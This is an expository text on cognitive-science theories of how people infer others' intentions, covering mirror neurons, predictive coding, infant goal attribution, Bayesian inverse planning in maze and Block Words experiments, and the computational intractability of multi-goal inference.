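*Action understanding and active inference* (Friston, Mattout and Kilner, 2011) tested part of the proposal in computer simulations. Active inference extends predictive coding by allowing the brain to reduce an error by moving the body to match its prediction. The simulations showed that the same representations can both produce a movement and represent the intention behind it when someone else makes it. If the brain works this way, the same cells would be active in both cases, as mirror neurons are.

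*Reflections on agranular architecture*, a paper on predictive coding in the motor cortex, suggests that people don't automatically copy everything they see because the brain changes how much weight it gives to errors in its predictions about the body's position. During action it gives these errors a high weight, and the muscles move the body to fulfil the prediction. During observation it gives them a low weight, so the same prediction can help explain another person's action without moving the observer's arm.

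The simulations show that such a system is possible, but they have limited bearing on Jekyll and Hyde because Friston and colleagues use "intention" to mean a motor intention. Their model represents movements as trajectories, and a trajectory implies an intention in the sense that it includes future states of the body. A model could predict the path of Jekyll's scalpel perfectly without representing whether he wants to heal or to hurt.

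### Where the first guess comes from

Csibra and Jacob agree that the motor system makes predictions when people watch each other, but they deny that people use these predictions to find out what others intend. To predict a movement from a goal, an observer must already have a goal in mind. They think she gets this goal from the scene, what she knows and where the agent is looking, and that her motor system then works out how the agent would achieve it. Csibra calls this process "action reconstruction". It takes the goal as its input, whereas direct matching treated the goal as the output.

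Jacob supports this with an argument from motor control. When someone reaches for a glass, the motor cortex sends a command to the muscles and a copy of it to another part of the brain, which uses the copy to predict what the movement will look and feel like. An observer has no copy of someone else's command. Some researchers have suggested that the observer could work backwards from the movement to the command and then to the intention, but Jacob objects that one movement can come from many intentions. He thinks that mirror neurons instead start from an intention and calculate the commands that would fulfil it. Engineers call this an inverse model because it goes from a desired result to the commands that produce it, but in goal inference it is part of the forward direction, from goal to behaviour.

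If Jacob is right, other parts of the brain must supply the intention. He suggests the superior temporal sulcus, where cells respond to the sight of other people's head, eye and body movements but have no motor role. He adds that nobody had yet found mirror neurons for head and eye movements, as one would expect if a purely visual system supplies the intention. That point has since weakened. *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons* describes an experiment by Shepherd and colleagues in which 30 of 153 neurons in another parietal area responded both when a monkey attended to a place and when it saw another monkey do so.

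The three accounts compare as follows.

| | Direct matching | Csibra and Jacob | Predictive coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | the observer's motor copy of the movement | the scene, interpreted outside the motor system | a first guess from the scene, revised in response to errors |
| Role of the observer's motor activity | to reveal the goal | to anticipate the agent's next movements | to produce predictions that test the goal |
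| What happens when two goals predict the same movement | the observer can't separate them | the scene decides | the scene decides |

*The affordance-matching hypothesis* groups Csibra's account with Kilner's because both say that mirror neurons compare what the observer sees with what she expects. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. Csibra allows that anticipating an action helps an observer to "verify and revise" her idea of the goal. This revision is the central process in predictive coding, but for Csibra it is one of several benefits of anticipation, which also lets an observer intervene in time, estimate an object's weight from the way someone lifts it, and coordinate her movements with another person's, as when two people carry a table.

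Defenders of predictive coding can reply that a first guess needn't be a good one. The context suggests a hypothesis, and prediction errors then correct it. An observer who expects the man in the gown to operate, and sees him slip the scalpel into his pocket, will see her prediction fail and look for another explanation. The goal she ends up with can therefore differ from the one she started with, which answers the charge that the theory assumes what it sets out to explain.

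But the reply works only when the rival goals predict different behaviour. It also doesn't explain how the observer finds a better guess. In the example of the squared number, she could use the error to work out that she should try something larger than 2, because numbers lie on a line and the slope of the function shows which direction reduces the error. Intentions have no such order. From a surprising movement, she can infer that "he means to operate" is probably wrong, but not whether to try "he is stealing it", "he is tidying up" or "he has been called away".

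Csibra describes a computer model by Oztop and colleagues that deals with this by starting with a complete list of the agent's possible goals. The model simulates the action for each goal in turn and stops when a simulation matches the movement. This is the simplest form of top-down prediction, and it works well when the list is short and supplied in advance.

### Whether the motor system is needed

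The recordings from monkeys don't settle whether Csibra or Kilner is right, because both expect mirror neurons to respond to context. A better test would be to alter the observer's motor system and see whether her judgments about other people's goals change.

Researchers have carried out the first half of this test. Press and colleagues describe experiments by Catmur and colleagues, who trained people to move their little finger whenever they saw someone move an index finger, and vice versa. After training, watching a little finger move activated the part of the motor cortex that controls the index finger. In another experiment, one group lifted a hand when they saw a foot lift, and a foot when they saw a hand lift. Parts of their premotor and parietal cortex that normally respond more to the sight of hands came to respond more to the sight of feet.

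The psychologist Gregory Hickok argues that these experiments are evidence against any role for mirror neurons in understanding actions, because the participants "presumably" didn't mistake one finger for the other. Press and colleagues reply that nobody had tested this. They also argue that it makes no difference whether mirror neurons are innate or come from experience. A child who often sees her own hand as she grasps something could learn to connect the sight with the movement, and later use that connection to interpret other people's actions.

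Patients with brain damage provide more direct evidence. Some can't use tools properly but still recognise what someone else is doing with a tool, even in mime, and others have the opposite problem. Jacob cites these cases, which Mahon and Caramazza collected, as evidence that people can recognise an action without being able to produce it. The cases concern what someone is doing more than why, so they don't directly test how people infer intentions. But if patients can recognise actions they can't perform, the ability to perform an action can't be essential for the lower levels of Kilner's hierarchy, at least in adults who learned the actions before their injury.

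Infants also form expectations about actions they can't yet perform. Csibra describes an experiment by Onishi and colleagues in which 15-month-olds watched a woman turn over two empty cups, pretend to pour something into one of them from an empty bottle, and then pretend to drink. The infants looked much longer when she "drank" from the cup she hadn't poured into. Infants of that age rarely drink from cups, can't pour from a bottle and don't yet pretend. Their expectation must have come from something other than their own motor skills, perhaps from watching adults.

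This evidence counts against the third step in Kilner's scheme, in which the observer uses her own motor system to make predictions, but not against top-down prediction in general. An observer could predict from experience, or by assuming that people act efficiently, and still revise her guess when the prediction failed.

### Evidence that observers predict

Observers seem to expect certain behaviour once they know an agent's goal. In experiments by Woodward, which Jacob describes, infants between five and eight months old repeatedly saw a hand reach for the same object. They then looked longer when the hand reached for a different object than when it reached for the familiar object by a new path. The infants seem to have treated the object as more important than the movement, as they would if they had formed an idea of the goal.

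Csibra notes that mirror neurons for grasping begin to fire hundreds of milliseconds before the hand reaches the object. This early firing isn't proof that the observer has inferred an intention, because a brain can anticipate a movement without knowing what it is for. Borroni and colleagues had people watch someone bend a wrist back and forth at a steady rhythm. The excitability of the observers' own wrist muscles rose and fell at the same rate, about 160 milliseconds ahead of the movement. The movement had no further goal, and its rhythm was enough to predict it.

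According to predictive coding, some neural activity represents the difference between what the brain expected and what it received. Koster-Hale and Saxe propose extending this idea to how people think about others' goals, beliefs and personalities. If they are right, an action that fits the context should produce little error, so cells that signal error should respond to it weakly.

The teacup experiment doesn't show this pattern. The frontal region responded more to a grasp in a meaningful context than to the same grasp against an empty background, although the context made the grasp easier to explain. This doesn't refute the theory, because the system must also contain cells that carry the predictions, and a brain scanner adds their activity to that of the error cells. The neurons that fired for a grasp behind a screen look more like prediction cells, since there was no visible grasp to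 compare a prediction with. But if defenders of the theory can attribute a stronger response to prediction and a weaker one to reduced error, the overall strength of a response can't test the theory, and they need some way to tell the two kinds of cell apart.

### Seeing what one expects

A system of this kind can also affect what an observer sees. In predictive coding, the brain estimates a movement by combining the top-down prediction with the signal from the eyes, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Suppose an observer expects a wrist to be 10 centimetres above a table, but the signal from her eyes indicates 12. If both are equally reliable, her best estimate is 11. In poor light, the visual signal might have four times the variance of her expectation, and her best estimate would then be 10.4.

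This bias is often useful, because a person whose expectations are usually right will make smaller errors on average by leaning towards them, especially when she can't see well. The monkeys that had learned there was food behind the screen were presumably right to expect a grasp.

Longer looking shows that an infant found something unexpected, but the infant may still have seen the movement exactly as it was. Similarly, a neuron that fires for a hidden grasp does not show that the monkey seemed to see one. To find out whether expectation changes perception itself, an experimenter has to measure what observers think they saw, for example by making the hand vanish mid-reach and asking where it was when it vanished.

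The bias becomes dangerous if the observer treats her adjusted impression as new evidence. Suppose the predicted wrist height is 10 centimetres for an intention to cure and 14 for an intention to harm, and the wrist is measured at 12. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the two intentions fit equally well and the likelihood ratio is 1. But an observer who already expects a cure may see the wrist at 11, which is 1 centimetre from the first prediction and 3 from the second. If she uses that figure as evidence, the likelihood ratio appears to be e^((3² − 1²)/(2 × 2²)), or about 2.7 in favour of curing, and her odds rise from 19 to 1 to about 52 to 1.

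She has counted the context twice, once in her prior odds and again in what she thinks she saw. A correctly built predictive coding system avoids this mistake because its lowest level compares each prediction with the original signal from the eyes. A witness who remembers only her impression of the movement no longer has that signal, so she can't repeat the comparison.

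## A figure crossing a maze and the scoring of rival goals

In the operating-theatre example, the probability of each grip under each intention was stipulated. A real observer can estimate these probabilities, even for movements she has never seen before, by assuming that agents take efficient means to their goals. If a man walks straight across a field to a gate, he probably wants to reach the gate. If he walks round three sides of the field instead, he probably wants something else as well, or he is avoiding something in the field, such as a bull.

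Without assuming that agents act efficiently, an observer can't even predict behaviour from a known goal. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, point out that someone who wants coffee could start by building a coffee machine or planting a coffee bush in the garden. Both would eventually produce coffee, but nobody expects them because there are much easier ways to get it. They compare the efficiency assumption to the visual system's assumption that light comes from above. It is useful because it is usually true, but it gives wrong answers when it is false.

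### A circle that jumps over a block

Infants seem to rely on this assumption before they can talk. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed infants a simple computer animation in which a small circle approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. The infants watched this repeatedly until they grew used to it. The experimenters then took the rectangle away and showed two new films. In one, the small circle made the same jump as before, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

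The infants looked longer at the jump, even though it was familiar and the straight path was new, so a simple preference for novelty can't explain the result. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reviews this experiment and a follow-up from 1999, and reports the effect at nine and twelve months. A control group first saw the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing and the jump was pointless. These infants didn't look longer at the jump when the rectangle was gone, which shows that the preference depended on the jump having earlier been a way to get past the rectangle.

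In *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely argue against the idea that infants just expect things to take the shortest path. A path can only be the shortest path *to* somewhere, they reply, so an infant with this expectation has already connected the movement with its end point. They add that infants use other measures of effort. For example, infants don't expect an agent to take a shorter path if it would have to squeeze through a narrow opening.

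This reply shows that infants represent a destination. It doesn't show that they think the circle wants anything, and Csibra and Gergely don't claim this. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), they distinguish two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only a future state of the world, while "it wanted to be on the other side" mentions a state of the chicken's mind. They suggest that infants begin with the first kind of explanation. *Goal attribution without agency cues*, a 1999 follow-up by Csibra, Gergely and colleagues, found the same pattern when infants had no sign that the shape moved by its own power.

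In these films the infants saw the small circle arrive, but Csibra, Bíró and colleagues (2003), in *One‐year‐old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, tested whether infants could infer a goal they never saw the agent reach. A large ball followed a small one across the screen. The small ball went through a narrow gap between two barriers, the large ball went round them, and both left the screen. When the experimenters widened the gap, twelve-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still went round. Another group saw the small ball stop afterwards, and these infants looked longer if the large ball went past it than if it stopped beside it.

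In *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, Wagner and Carey (2005) worried that a ball going past might simply be more interesting to watch. They repeated the second test with 20 infants, controlled for the total amount of motion, and added a condition in which the film didn't begin with a chase. Csibra counts their result as a replication.

The efficiency assumption links an action, a goal and a set of obstacles, so an observer who knows any two can work out something about the third. One-year-olds can apparently infer obstacles too. When they saw a shape jump on its way to its goal while a screen hid the area beneath it, they expected a barrier behind the screen.

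To choose between several destinations, though, an observer needs to know how much more probable a path is under one than under another.

### Turning efficiency into a score

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turn the efficiency assumption into a calculation. They start with a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each. A planner calculates the likelihood of each movement under each goal, given the layout. The observer then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying prior probability by likelihood for every goal on the list and dividing each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

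The planner works on a grid. A step to a neighbouring square costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2, and staying put costs 1 until the agent reaches its goal, when the costs stop. A perfect planner would always take the cheapest route. Real agents hesitate and wander, so Baker and colleagues assume that the agent usually makes the better move but sometimes makes a worse one:

P(move | goal) = e^(−β × cost of this move) / Σ e^(−β × cost of each possible move)

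Here, the cost of a move includes the rest of the journey to the goal. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 it moves at random, and at very high values it almost never makes a mistake. Researchers call an agent that chooses this way Boltzmann-rational.

Suppose a figure stands on an open grid, with goal A five squares to the east and goal B five squares to the north. Let β be 1, and suppose that while the observer watches, the figure steps either east or north, though it can turn back later. If the figure wants A, a journey that begins with a step east costs 5. A journey that begins with a step north costs 7, because the figure has to undo that step. The probability of a step east under A is therefore

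e^(−5) / (e^(−5) + e^(−7)) = 0.881

Under B the costs are reversed, so the probability of a step east is 0.119. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, one step east raises the probability of A to 0.881, and a second raises it to 0.982. Each step east multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.881/0.119, or about 7.4.

Now add goal C, eight squares to the east. A step east is the right move for C as well, and a step north wastes the same two moves, so the probability of a step east under C is also 0.881. With equal prior probabilities for all three goals, the calculation gives:

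| Goal | Before any move | After one step east | After two steps east |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 5 squares east | 0.333 | 0.468 | 0.4955 |
| B, 5 squares north | 0.333 | 0.063 | 0.009 |
| C, 8 squares east | 0.333 | 0.468 | 0.4955 |

The next three steps east don't help to decide between A and C. By the time the figure reaches A, the probability of B has fallen to about 0.00002, while A and C still have almost exactly 0.5 each. Scoring by prediction has eliminated B but left A and C tied because they predict the same behaviour, as with the taxi and the wasp.

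### People watching aliens

Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals the way this model does. They told 16 participants that they would see films of intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. An alien appeared as a small circle on a grid 17 squares wide and nine high, with three marked goals. Two goals were always in the upper and lower right corners, and the third's position varied. A wall rose from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 films paused partway through the journey, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

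The researchers compared three models, which used the same kind of planner but made different assumptions about goals:

- In the fixed-goal model, the alien has one destination and keeps it.
- In the changing-goal model, it may switch to another destination after any move.
- In the subgoal model, it may visit some other place on the way to its final destination.

They also tested a simple rule that looks only at the latest move and picks the goal the alien has just moved towards.

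In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched one or more complete journeys by the same alien. They then judged whether it would take a direct route from a new starting point or one that went through a particular place. The table shows the correlation between each model's answers and the average human judgment, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

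| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal during the journey | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Earlier goal, in hindsight | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Route from a new starting point | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal model did badly because it could explain a change of direction only as clumsiness. In the third experiment it always predicted the direct route. People who had seen an alien pass through the same spot from several starting points expected it to go there again, and the subgoal model predicted the same. The changing-goal model treated each detour as a change of goal and so predicted more changes of goal.

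Baker and colleagues note that a goal with enough subgoals fits any path perfectly, since the observer can put one at every turn. If a man's walk home from work wobbles slightly, he may have had a reason for each wobble, but more likely he was just walking home. Their model gives complicated goals a lower prior probability, so adding a subgoal gives a more probable explanation only if it makes the path much more likely. The evidence for a subgoal is stronger when the detour is long, when the agent makes it repeatedly, and when no wall explains it.

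In the first experiment, the simple rule scored 0.96 against 0.97 for the best model. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but it is weak evidence that people usually need a model of planning. In most of the films, the latest move pointed to the same goal as the whole path. The rule failed mainly in films where the wall had a gap. In some of these, the alien went round the wall anyway, and its latest moves were equally consistent with the upper and lower goals. People rated the upper goal nearly twice as likely as the lower one, presumably because an alien heading for the lower goal would have used the gap. The planning models produced similar ratings, but the simple rule rated the two goals about equally.

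No single model matched people's judgments best in all three experiments, and the best value of β ranged from 0.5 for the changing-goal model in the second to 5 for the subgoal model in the third. Baker and colleagues point out that in each experiment the model closest to people's judgments also gave the aliens' movements the highest probability. They suggest that people choose whichever kind of goal best explains what they are watching. This is plausible, but it requires people to already have the right kind of goal among their options.

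The correlations also measure only how closely the models agree with the participants' ratings. The experimenters laid out each path with a destination in mind, but they did not compare the models' answers with that destination. The results are good evidence that people infer goals from simple paths roughly as the models do, but they don't show whether either would be right about a real agent.

### Breaking a tie

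In the films with a solid wall, people faced the same kind of tie as the observer who can't decide between A and C. The shortest paths to the upper and lower goals both went round the end of the wall, and people gave the two goals similar probabilities until the alien had passed it. When the alien then stepped towards one goal, the uncertainty disappeared.

Watching for longer would also help to tell whether the goal is A or C, but only once the figure reaches A. Suppose the figure can also stay where it is, with the usual penalty of 1 anywhere except at its goal. If it pauses at A for one turn, the odds are 3.2 to 1 that A is its goal. The odds are no higher because a figure heading for C might also pause there. If it takes another step east instead, the odds are 6.2 to 1 in favour of C.

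Instead of waiting, an observer who can change the layout could put a barrier on one square of the line between A and C. A figure heading for C then has to step north at some point and come back later. It loses nothing by stepping north early, so at the start it is equally likely to step north or east. A figure heading for A still steps east with probability 0.881. A step north now multiplies the odds in favour of C over A by 0.5/0.119, or about 4.2. A step east, which did not help distinguish A from C on the open grid, now multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 1.8.

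A barrier between the figure and A would not break the tie, because it would force the same detour on the way to either goal. The gap in Baker's wall was informative because it shortened the route to the lower goal but not the route to the upper one.

Or she could move the figure. If it starts on the square just beyond A, with C two squares further on, a step west is more likely if its goal is A, and a step east if its goal is C. If those are its only two options, a single step gives odds of 7.4 to 1 in favour of the goal in that direction. The infant experiments use the same idea. When the small circle jumps over the block, it could be heading for the large circle or for the place where the large circle is. Woodward's experiments with a reaching hand separated these possibilities by swapping the two objects.

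A new situation helps only if the goal stays the same. Baker and colleagues told their participants that they were watching the same alien each time, but a person's goal may change from one day to the next. The rival goals must also predict different behaviour in the new situation. Rearranging the walls cannot show whether a figure goes to A to eat or to hide, though removing the food might.

### The list and the planner

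Inverse planning scores possible goals but doesn't generate them. In the first two maze experiments, the researchers gave both the participants and the models three marked destinations. In the third, the subgoal model could treat any square as a goal or a subgoal. The grid's 136 squares make about 18,000 pairs, few enough for a computer to check, but outside a maze the possible goals have no obvious limit.

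An observer also can't tell from the calculation that the true goal is missing from her list. If the figure on the open grid is heading for a point twenty squares to the east, an observer who has listed only A, B and C will still give A and C probabilities of 0.4955 each after two steps. The three probabilities add up to 1 because she divided by their total.

The observer also has to assume how the agent plans. With β at 0.1 instead of 1, the first step east would raise the probability of A over B only from 0.5 to 0.55. An agent may also plan badly in ways that no value of β describes, or plan well from false information. Baker's models assume that the alien knows the whole layout. If the alien wanted the lower goal but hadn't noticed the gap, it would go round the wall, and the models would wrongly favour the upper goal. Baker and colleagues hope to extend their method to agents with incomplete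 knowledge, but note that finding the best plan for such an agent is computationally intractable. Even an observer who knew the agent's goal would then have to use approximations to predict what it would do.

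## A word built from blocks and the search for candidate goals

In the maze films, the experimenters marked three destinations, and the alien wanted one at a time. People often want several things at once. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) describes a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble. He goes to the kitchen, finds a sour apple, puts it aside, keeps searching and happily eats a candy bar. She concludes that he was hungry and also wanted something sweet, since hunger alone wouldn't explain why he passed over the apple.

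An observer who allows for combinations of goals has far more hypotheses to test. Each test is easy, but there are soon too many to run. If there are 20 goals that an agent might or might not have, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations, and each further goal doubles the number. In *Intentional communication*, van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues imagine a mind that performs a trillion operations a second, one for each neuron on a generous estimate of how many neurons there are. If it could test one combination per operation, 20 goals would take it about a microsecond, 60 goals would take 13 days, and 90 would take 39 million years.

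Blokpoel shows that the maze models avoid this problem. When an agent has a single goal, each extra destination adds just one more score to calculate. In the changing-goal model, three destinations and ten moves allow 3^10, or 59,049, sequences of goals, but each goal depends only on the one before it. After each move, the observer can therefore keep only the best sequence ending in each destination, so the whole search takes fewer than a hundred comparisons. This shortcut doesn't work for goals held at the same time, because any action may depend on all of them. Blokpoel proves that inferring several simultaneous goals is NP-hard.

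### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. For an input of size 50, the square is 2,500, while the exponential 2^50 is more than 10^15.

NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" is quick to check once someone supplies a solution, although finding the solution may take very long. The safe with the twelve-digit code is similar, since a single try is enough to confirm the right code. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most mathematicians believe that none exists, but nobody has proved this.

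Blokpoel's proof starts from a logic puzzle known to be NP-hard. The puzzle has statements, each true or false, and conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every condition. Blokpoel turns each statement into a goal that the agent may or may not have, and each condition into an action that the agent performs only if the condition holds. An observer with a fast way to find goals that explain all the actions could then solve any such puzzle fast.

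Suppose the boy would search the kitchen only if he was hungry, wanted something sweet or was fetching something for his mother. Seeing him search rules out one of the eight combinations of those three goals, the one in which he has none of them. His mother can check the other seven one by one. But with hundreds of goals and many overlapping conditions, each action still leaves most combinations possible, and no known method always finds a good combination quickly.

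The result concerns the problem itself, so it applies to every method of solving it. Van Rooij and colleagues say that no algorithm in any neural mechanism could solve the unrestricted problem quickly, and they list predictive coding among the ways a brain might attempt it. Top-down prediction is a good way to check a proposed combination of goals, but checking was already easy compared with finding the right combination.

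If P ≠ NP, as most mathematicians believe, no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem, but some cases can still be easy. The mother understood her son without effort, so something must have made his case easy.

### Restrictions that make the problem easier

Blokpoel examines which restrictions would make the inference tractable.

| Restriction | Tractable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The observer sees few actions | No | A single action can depend on all the goals at once |
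| The observer sees many actions | No | The extra actions may have nothing to do with the goals |
| Each goal has few possible values | No | Two values, held or not held, already make the problem hard |
| Few goals are in play | Yes | The number of combinations stays small |
| One combination is very probable | Yes | Known methods find such an explanation quickly |

More evidence can break a tie between two goals, but the table shows that more observations alone don't make the search easier. The search gets easier when the evidence points strongly to one combination, which makes both under-determination and intractability less of a problem.

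An exception arises when the observer cares about only some of the agent's goals. Van Rooij and colleagues mention a driver who signals to another driver at night that her lights are off, while also trying to drive safely and stay on his route. She only wants to know what the signal means, but his other goals also affect what he does, so she has to allow for every combination of them to work out how probable each meaning is. Even if the signal is unambiguous, this is tractable only when the number of other goals is small.

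Blokpoel predicts that people will infer goals slowly or badly when an agent has many goals and no combination of them stands out. This prediction could help test whether people infer goals by inverse planning.

### Why approximation isn't enough

Even if the brain needs only a good approximation rather than the best answer, finding a combination that is approximately the most probable is still intractable in general. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij make this point in the title of a letter to a journal, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*. Estimating the probabilities by random sampling is also intractable in general, according to Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*.

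Computer scientists usually require the value of an approximate answer to be within some bound of the best possible value, as Kwisthout (2015) explains, and in goal inference that value is a probability. Suppose the probability is 0.41 that the boy is looking for a candy bar for himself and 0.40 that he is looking for one for his mother. The second answer is an excellent approximation in probability, but it gives him a different goal.

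Blokpoel adds that if the brain approximates, the approximation is the real theory of what the brain does, and its defenders still have to show that it is tractable. *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?* (Blokpoel, Kwisthout and van Rooij, 2012) questions a similar claim by the philosopher Andy Clark, that predictive coding makes Bayesian inference tractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that approximations often work in computer simulations, but say they can't work on all inputs, only on those with some special property that the method exploits. Anyone proposing a theory of goal inference should therefore identify that property. Van Rooij and colleagues also admit that their analysis leaves out part of the difficulty, because they assume that the observer already knows which goals are relevant.

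### The cost of testing one goal

The time an observer needs depends on how long each test takes as well as the number of tests. To score a goal, the standard method calculates in advance the best action for every situation the agent might meet. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues reduced this computation by assuming that the agent doesn't plan for every situation either. In their program, sequential inverse plan search, the simulated agent examines a limited number of possible situations, picks a promising one, acts on its partial plan and then plans again. The observer extends the simulated plan only when the agent reaches the end of it or does something unexpected.

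This also helps with agents who plan badly. In one maze, an agent needs several keys to reach a blue gem, but uses its first key on a door that only brings it closer, and gets stuck. The program still infers that it wanted the blue gem. In a pilot study with eight people, the program's answers correlated with human judgments at 0.89, against 0.51 for a version of the standard method. In this kind of maze, the program took 0.86 seconds per step on average, compared with 154 for the standard method and about 7 for a version of it that knew the agent's path in advance.

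The program chose among 3 to 20 goals that the researchers had supplied, and they name this as a limitation. A later paper from the same group, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, gives the cost of scoring every goal on a list:

cost ∝ number of goals × planning budget × number of steps

The planning budget is the amount of search that the observer simulates for each goal at each step. With 20 goals, a budget of 100 and ten steps, the observer needs at most 20,000 units of search. Doubling the number of goals only doubles this limit, but the number of goals may itself grow exponentially with another quantity, a possibility that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit to *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2013). If the 20 goals can occur in any combination, the limit rises to more than a billion units.

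### Guessing a word from its blocks

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a game called Block Words to study how people find candidate goals. An agent stacks lettered blocks into a tower that spells an English word from top to bottom, and the observer has to guess the word before the tower is finished. Earlier versions gave observers a list of 5 to 20 words. In this version, observers knew only that the word had three to eight letters and that the blocks on the table could spell it, which left between 145 and 807 possible words, depending on the blocks.

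The researchers designed 16 scenarios and recruited 100 people, each of whom watched eight. The film paused at several points, and participants typed in as many guesses as they liked and deleted any they had given up. The researchers divided the probability equally among the guesses on each person's list. For a correct guess, they paid 10 cents divided by the number of guesses on the list, so participants earned less for longer lists.

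Their model works like this after each move:

1. It proposes a few words. It usually starts from the tower the agent has just added to and completes it with letters that often go with those already there. If the tower doesn't look like part of a word, it considers whether the agent was trying to reach a block underneath, and failing that it tries another tower.
2. For each proposed word, it simulates how an agent with a limited planning budget would have stacked the blocks from the beginning.
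3. It gives each new word a weight, using the formula below.
4. It multiplies the weights of the words it already had by the probability of the latest move under each.
5. It draws a small sample from all these words, favouring those with high weights, and merges any duplicates.

The weight of a new word is:

weight = P(word) × P(moves | word) / P(proposing the word)

The first two terms are the prior probability and the likelihood. Dividing by the third corrects for the model proposing some words more readily than others. Suppose that *pink* and *sink* explain the moves equally well, and the first two terms multiply to 0.01 for each. If the model proposes *pink* with probability 0.4 and *sink* with probability 0.1, it will propose *pink* four times as often. But each proposal of *pink* gets a weight of 0.025, and each proposal of *sink* gets 0.1, so on average the two words receive equal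 support. Without the division, the letters on the tower would count twice, once in suggesting the word and again in supporting it.

The second step lets a word the model proposes late catch up with words proposed earlier, because the model scores it on the whole sequence of moves, not just the latest move.

The paper illustrates the filtering with the word *pink*. The agent puts *i* on top of *n* and *k*, and the model proposes *pink*. Then the agent puts *t* on top of *p*. An agent who wanted to spell *pink* would have no reason to cover the *p*, so this move is evidence against *pink*. If the model only completed towers, *pink* would still be a good guess, because the tower still reads *ink*.

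The maze formula gives a rough estimate of how much this should count against *pink*. Suppose the agent is holding *t* and can put it on the table or on *p*, and each time it picks up or puts down a block counts as one action. If it wants *pink* and puts *t* on the table, it needs 3 actions in all, because it then has to pick up *p* and place it on *i*. If it puts *t* on *p*, it needs 5, because it also has to take *t* off again and put it down. With β at 1, the value the researchers used, an agent who wanted *pink* would cover the *p* with probability e^(−5) / (e^(−3) + e^(−5)), or 0.119. So *pink* loses most of its weight and is likely to drop out at the fifth step.

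### People compared with the models

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this hybrid model with exact inference, which scored every possible word from the start, and with a proposal-only model, which made guesses from the towers but never tested them against a simulated plan. They ran the hybrid and proposal-only models with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 samples.

They measured how similar the models' guesses were to people's by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each word, adding these up, and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If people split their guesses equally between *take* and *make*, and a model splits its own between *take* and *fake*, the smaller probabilities add up to 0.5 and the larger ones to 1.5, so the overlap is one third. The accuracy column in the table gives the average probability on the correct word, including judgments from early in each film, when nobody could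 be confident.

| | Overlap with people's guesses | Probability on the correct word | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.439 (one group with another) | 0.139 | not measured |
| Exact inference | 0.309 | 0.153 | 7.31 |
| Hybrid model | 0.336–0.354 | 0.153–0.183 | 0.08–0.95 |
| Proposals only | 0.303–0.318 | 0.132–0.141 | 0.0004–0.003 |

The hybrid model resembled people most when it used only two samples. With two samples, it was as accurate as exact inference and about 90 times faster. With more samples, it was more accurate than exact inference, even though it considered only a handful of words and exact inference considered them all. This is possible because exact inference is exact only given its assumptions about which words are likely and how agents plan. Those assumptions may not have fitted here, because the researchers chose the words and designed the moves themselves.

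The differences in overlap are modest, and there are reasons to be cautious about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned the models' settings to match the same human guesses they then compared the models with, and the hybrid model had more settings to tune than exact inference. They also excluded 139 of the 800 responses because the participants had added guesses without removing any. Those participants may have misunderstood the instructions, as the researchers assume, but excluding them could also make people look more like a model that filters its guesses. On another measure of similarity, the proposal-only model did slightly better than the hybrid with 20 or 50 samples, but not better than the hybrid with two.

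The evidence that people test their guesses is stronger in the scenarios designed for that purpose, where some natural guesses made no sense given the earlier moves. The hybrid model's overlap with people was 0.361 to 0.392, against 0.314 for exact inference and 0.328 to 0.339 for proposals alone. People gave the correct word an average probability of 0.179, more than the proposal-only model did at any setting. In one of these scenarios the word was *stake*, and a tower reading *ake* fitted *take*, *make* and *fake* equally well. Then the agent put the *m* block on the *f* block. Someone spelling *make* would have put the *m* straight onto the tower, and someone spelling *fake* wouldn't have covered the *f*. People and both models that simulate plans shifted towards *take*, but the proposal-only model didn't.

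Other scenarios had a misleading start. In one, the word was *mother*, but the first moves suggested *atom* and *custom*. People and the hybrid model kept favouring those words for a while after the agent had begun to build something else. The proposal-only model dropped them sooner because it doesn't retain its earlier guesses. Exact inference also favoured *tom*, *atom* and *custom* at first in this scenario, although the researchers had expected it to avoid such mistakes. Across all the misleading scenarios, it gave the correct word an average probability of 0.109, about the same as people (0.112) and less than the other two models. These mistakes therefore can't all come from failing to think of the right word. Some seem to be reasonable conclusions from misleading evidence.

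### Words that don't come to mind

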